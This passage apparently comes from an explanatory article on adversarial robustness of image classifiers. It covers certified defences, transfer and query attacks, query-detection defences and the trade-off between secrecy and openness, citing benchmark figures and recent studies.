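A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated limit can alter the model's label for a given input. In the toy classifier, changes of up to 0.05 per pixel reduce the cat's lead by at most 0.05 × 6 = 0.3. That leaves a lead of at least 0.1, so the label must stay "cat".

Interval bound propagation produces such proofs for networks by passing a range of possible values through each layer. The ranges tend to become wider than necessary. Even in the toy case, calculating each score's range separately gives a cat score of at least 2.55 and a dog score of at most 2.75. These ranges overlap, so the method can't prove that the label is safe, even though it is.

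Researchers summarise such results as certified accuracy, which *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) defines as the share of test pictures for which a program proves the model robust within the budget. One model on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list, from 2020, comes with a proof. Its certified accuracy of 32.24% is close to its 32.64% accuracy under AutoAttack, but it classifies only 44.73% of ordinary pictures correctly. The 2026 study still uses a seven-layer network and small pictures.

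Randomised smoothing works with almost any network, because it needs only the network's answers. It goes like this:

1. Make many copies of the picture and add different random noise to each, with standard deviation σ.
2. Classify every copy and count the labels.
3. Return the most common label.
4. Use the counts to calculate a radius within which that label can't change.

The radius is an L2 distance:

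r = (σ / 2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here p₁ is a cautiously low estimate of the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and p₂ is a cautiously high estimate for the runner-up label. As in the spheres experiment, Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.25, p₁ = 0.90 and p₂ = 0.10, the radius is 0.125 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.32.

The method works because an attacker who moves the picture also moves the cloud of noisy copies. If the move is short compared with the noise, the old and new clouds largely overlap, so most of the votes stay the same. In this example, a move of length 0.1 can cut the winner's share from 90% to no lower than 81%. A move of 0.32 can cut it to 50%, where the runner-up could tie.

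The guarantee covers every change with an L2 length below 0.32, whatever method the attacker uses, apart from a small chance that the noisy copies were unrepresentative. The attacker could change one colour value of one pixel by 81 of 255 brightness levels without affecting the label. If he spreads the change evenly over the 150,528 values of a colour photograph, the guarantee covers only about a fifth of a level per value. Moving every value by 4/255, the usual ImageNet budget, gives an L2 length of 6.1, about 19 times the guaranteed radius. More noise would increase the radius if the votes stayed the same, but it also makes the copies harder to classify.

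### Do certificates make a model secure?

In *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, Andrew Cullen and colleagues argue mainly that a certificate doesn't show whether the model's label is correct. If an attacker has already altered a picture of a cat so that the model confidently labels it "dog", the model can certify that label. A classifier that gave every picture the same label could certify all of them.

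Cullen and colleagues also point out that rotating or shifting a picture usually falls outside the guarantee, and that the radius is often too small to rule out changes people can't see. An attacker who can see the certificates learns where he needn't search, so they want to restrict access to trusted users. They also worry that a company that believes its model is "guaranteed" robust will neglect other protection.

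The strongest argument for certificates is that a better attack can't overturn them, unlike the many defences that looked robust only until somebody designed the right attack. Cullen and colleagues accept that partial protection is still an improvement, but think a misleading promise could make users complacent.

Cullen and colleagues' main objection applies to a single input of unknown origin. It is much weaker against certified accuracy, because testers calculate that on pictures whose correct labels they know. If a model has a certified accuracy of 32%, an attacker who starts from similar pictures and stays within the budget will fail on at least about 32% of them. Certificates therefore seem more useful for comparing models than for deciding whether to trust a particular upload, though Cullen and colleagues do treat a missing certificate as a warning about that upload.

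### How transfer attacks fare

Most attackers don't have the victim model's parameters. Adversarial training makes it much harder for them to transfer adversarial examples from another model, although a large benchmark by Wang and colleagues seems to show the opposite. In it, the plain iterative attack produced a wrong label on 39.7% of pictures for an adversarially trained network, about five times the 7.5% for the undefended ViT.

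The likely explanation is ordinary error, which the benchmark counts as a successful attack. Very different attacks on the adversarially trained network have similar success rates, mostly between 38% and 51%. Wang and colleagues don't report how often this network is wrong without an attack, but these similar rates suggest about 40%.

Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) do report errors on unaltered pictures in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, and their results support this reading. Their 17 defended ImageNet models got 28.3% of these pictures wrong on average. The average rose only to 30.0% under nine transfer attacks built on undefended surrogates.

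Some attacks in the benchmark still worked against the adversarially trained network. Assuming the network gets 38% of ordinary pictures wrong, the plain attack fooled it on only about 3% of the rest, but OPS fooled it on about 37%, and DRA, which retrains the surrogate to make its gradients follow the distribution of real pictures, on about 53%. These attacks had a perturbation limit of 16/255, four times the one RobustBench uses for ImageNet.

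The targeted results are easier to interpret, because ordinary errors rarely produce the class the attacker wants. Against the adversarially trained network, every targeted attack except OPS produced the chosen class on at most 0.3% of pictures. OPS is listed at 45.2%. This figure is suspicious, because OPS did better on all five defended models than on any of the seven undefended victims, where its highest rate was 34.3%. That could happen if Wang and colleagues counted any wrong label as a success on the defended models. They don't explain the figure, so it is weak evidence that an attacker can choose a defended model's output.

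Djilani and colleagues count only pictures whose label changes, which largely avoids the problem of ordinary errors. The table shows how often their attacks, with a budget of 4/255, changed the label assigned by two adversarially trained ImageNet models.

| Attack | What the attacker has | ResNet-50 | Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best transfer attack | An undefended surrogate | 2.9% | 1.1% |
| SignFlip | The victim's labels | 4.3% | 1.7% |
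| Square Attack | The victim's scores | 16.1% | 8.7% |
| AutoAttack | The victim's parameters | 43.8% | 26.0% |

LGV, the transfer attack that did best on the defended ResNet-50, succeeded 90% of the time on an undefended one.

An attacker can adapt by using a defended surrogate, which raised success rates against defended victims by an average of 6.4 percentage points over undefended surrogates. The GHOST attack's success rate on Swin-L rose from 0.5% to 8.2%. Against an undefended victim, defended surrogates did 35 points worse on average. Fenaux and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR-10. Their defended models misclassified 12.3% of unaltered pictures, 16.9% under the best attack from undefended surrogates, and 29.5% under the best attack from a defended one. Earlier benchmarks that used only undefended surrogates therefore made defended models look safer than they are.

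Combining a robust model with an ordinary one can also make some attacks more successful. Djilani and colleagues found that such a combination ranked second of nine under AutoAttack, but that several transfer attacks fooled it more often than they fooled models with only standard adversarial training. They suggest that attacks built on ordinary surrogates exploit the ordinary model in the combination.

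### Spotting a series of queries

A query attack sends the victim model a long series of nearly identical inputs, which most users have no reason to do. A detector can spot this by reducing each picture to a short fingerprint, with similar pictures getting similar fingerprints, and comparing it with the fingerprints of recent queries. If too many match, the service can block the account or stop answering. A limit of 40 similar pictures would catch NES during its first gradient estimate, which takes 50 noisy copies.

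Such detectors work well against standard query attacks, but adaptive attackers have often got past them. An attacker can send a few test queries to learn how different two pictures must be before the detector treats them as unrelated, then space his real queries just beyond that distance. He can also crop, rotate or recolour each query to change its fingerprint. He may need extra queries with these methods, because he learns less about the slope at any one point from widely spaced pictures.

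An attacker can also evade the detector by opening more accounts. If the detector keeps a separate record for each account and allows 50 similar queries per account, the 11,550 queries of a typical targeted NES attack would take 231 accounts. A shared record would prevent this, but the service would have to store fingerprints of everyone's queries, and the detector might raise an alarm whenever many people uploaded the same popular picture.

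A cap on the total number of queries is simpler. Fenaux and colleagues say that rate limits can counter most query attacks, but they don't test this. The cap would have to be very low to protect a model with no other defence, since Square Attack needed a median of 11 queries on ResNet-50. Neither a cap nor a detector stops a transfer attack, because the attacker may need to submit only one input.

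### Secrecy and openness

The results for the defended ResNet-50 give a rough idea of how much secrecy helps the defender. An attacker succeeded on 44% of pictures with the parameters, 16% with only the scores, and 3% with only an undefended surrogate. But secrecy protects less when a company builds on a public pretrained model.

Publishing a defence's code lets outsiders find mistakes in it. Cullen and colleagues want open code for certified defences so that people can audit it and trust the results more. They point to OpenDP, an open project for privacy tools where both the code and the proofs are checked. SABRE would have been just as weak if its test code had been kept secret, but Carlini would have had more trouble discovering the weakness.

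Fenaux and colleagues estimated how much it helps an attacker to learn only whether a model is defended. They treated the problem as a game in which the defender chooses a model to minimise errors and the attacker chooses a surrogate to maximise them. The table shows the error rates for one attack, VNI-FGSM, on ImageNet.

| Attacker's surrogate | Undefended victim | Defended victim |
|---|---|---|
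| Undefended | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If the defender announces that the model is defended, the attacker uses a defended surrogate and causes an error rate of 36.41%. If the defender instead uses an undefended model 21.5% of the time and keeps the choice secret, the attacker can't reliably match the surrogate to the model. The error rate is then 36.07% whichever surrogate the attacker picks, which is 0.34 percentage points lower than with the announcement.

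Across two datasets and nine attacks, disclosure made the defender worse off in 11 of 18 cases, by 0.02 to 1.04 points. These losses are small and depend on the defender having to commit to one kind of model. In a game like this, a defender could announce the 21.5% itself without being worse off, as long as nobody knew which model would answer next. The study doesn't measure how much the defender would lose by publishing the parameters, but the ResNet-50 results suggest that loss is far larger.

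A designer can keep a small part of the system secret, such as a key, and publish the rest. Gmail's defence works this way and still offers some protection when the attacker knows everything except the key. A company that suspects a leak can train a new model with a new key, which is easier than replacing an entire secret design.

### Access, predictability and the small change

Secrecy, query limits and detectors restrict an attacker's access to the model. They hinder an attacker who has to refine a particular input against a remote service, but query limits and detectors have no effect on a model that runs on his own computer.

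When a defence uses a secret key or random noise, the attacker can still submit any input, but he can't be sure in advance how the model will respond. This is a serious problem for a forger with one attempt, but a smaller one for a spammer, who needs only some of his messages to get through.

Adversarial training and certificates defend against small changes to an input. The attacker can still make a larger change, so these defences help most when a larger change would spoil the attack, as it might for the advertising network but not for the boxing pirate.

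None of these defences removes ordinary errors, and adversarial training often adds to them. On average, the undefended ImageNet models tested by Fenaux and colleagues misclassified 24.2% of unaltered pictures, and the defended ones misclassified 28.3%. An attacker who can submit any picture and use any wrong label would therefore find the defended models slightly easier to exploit.
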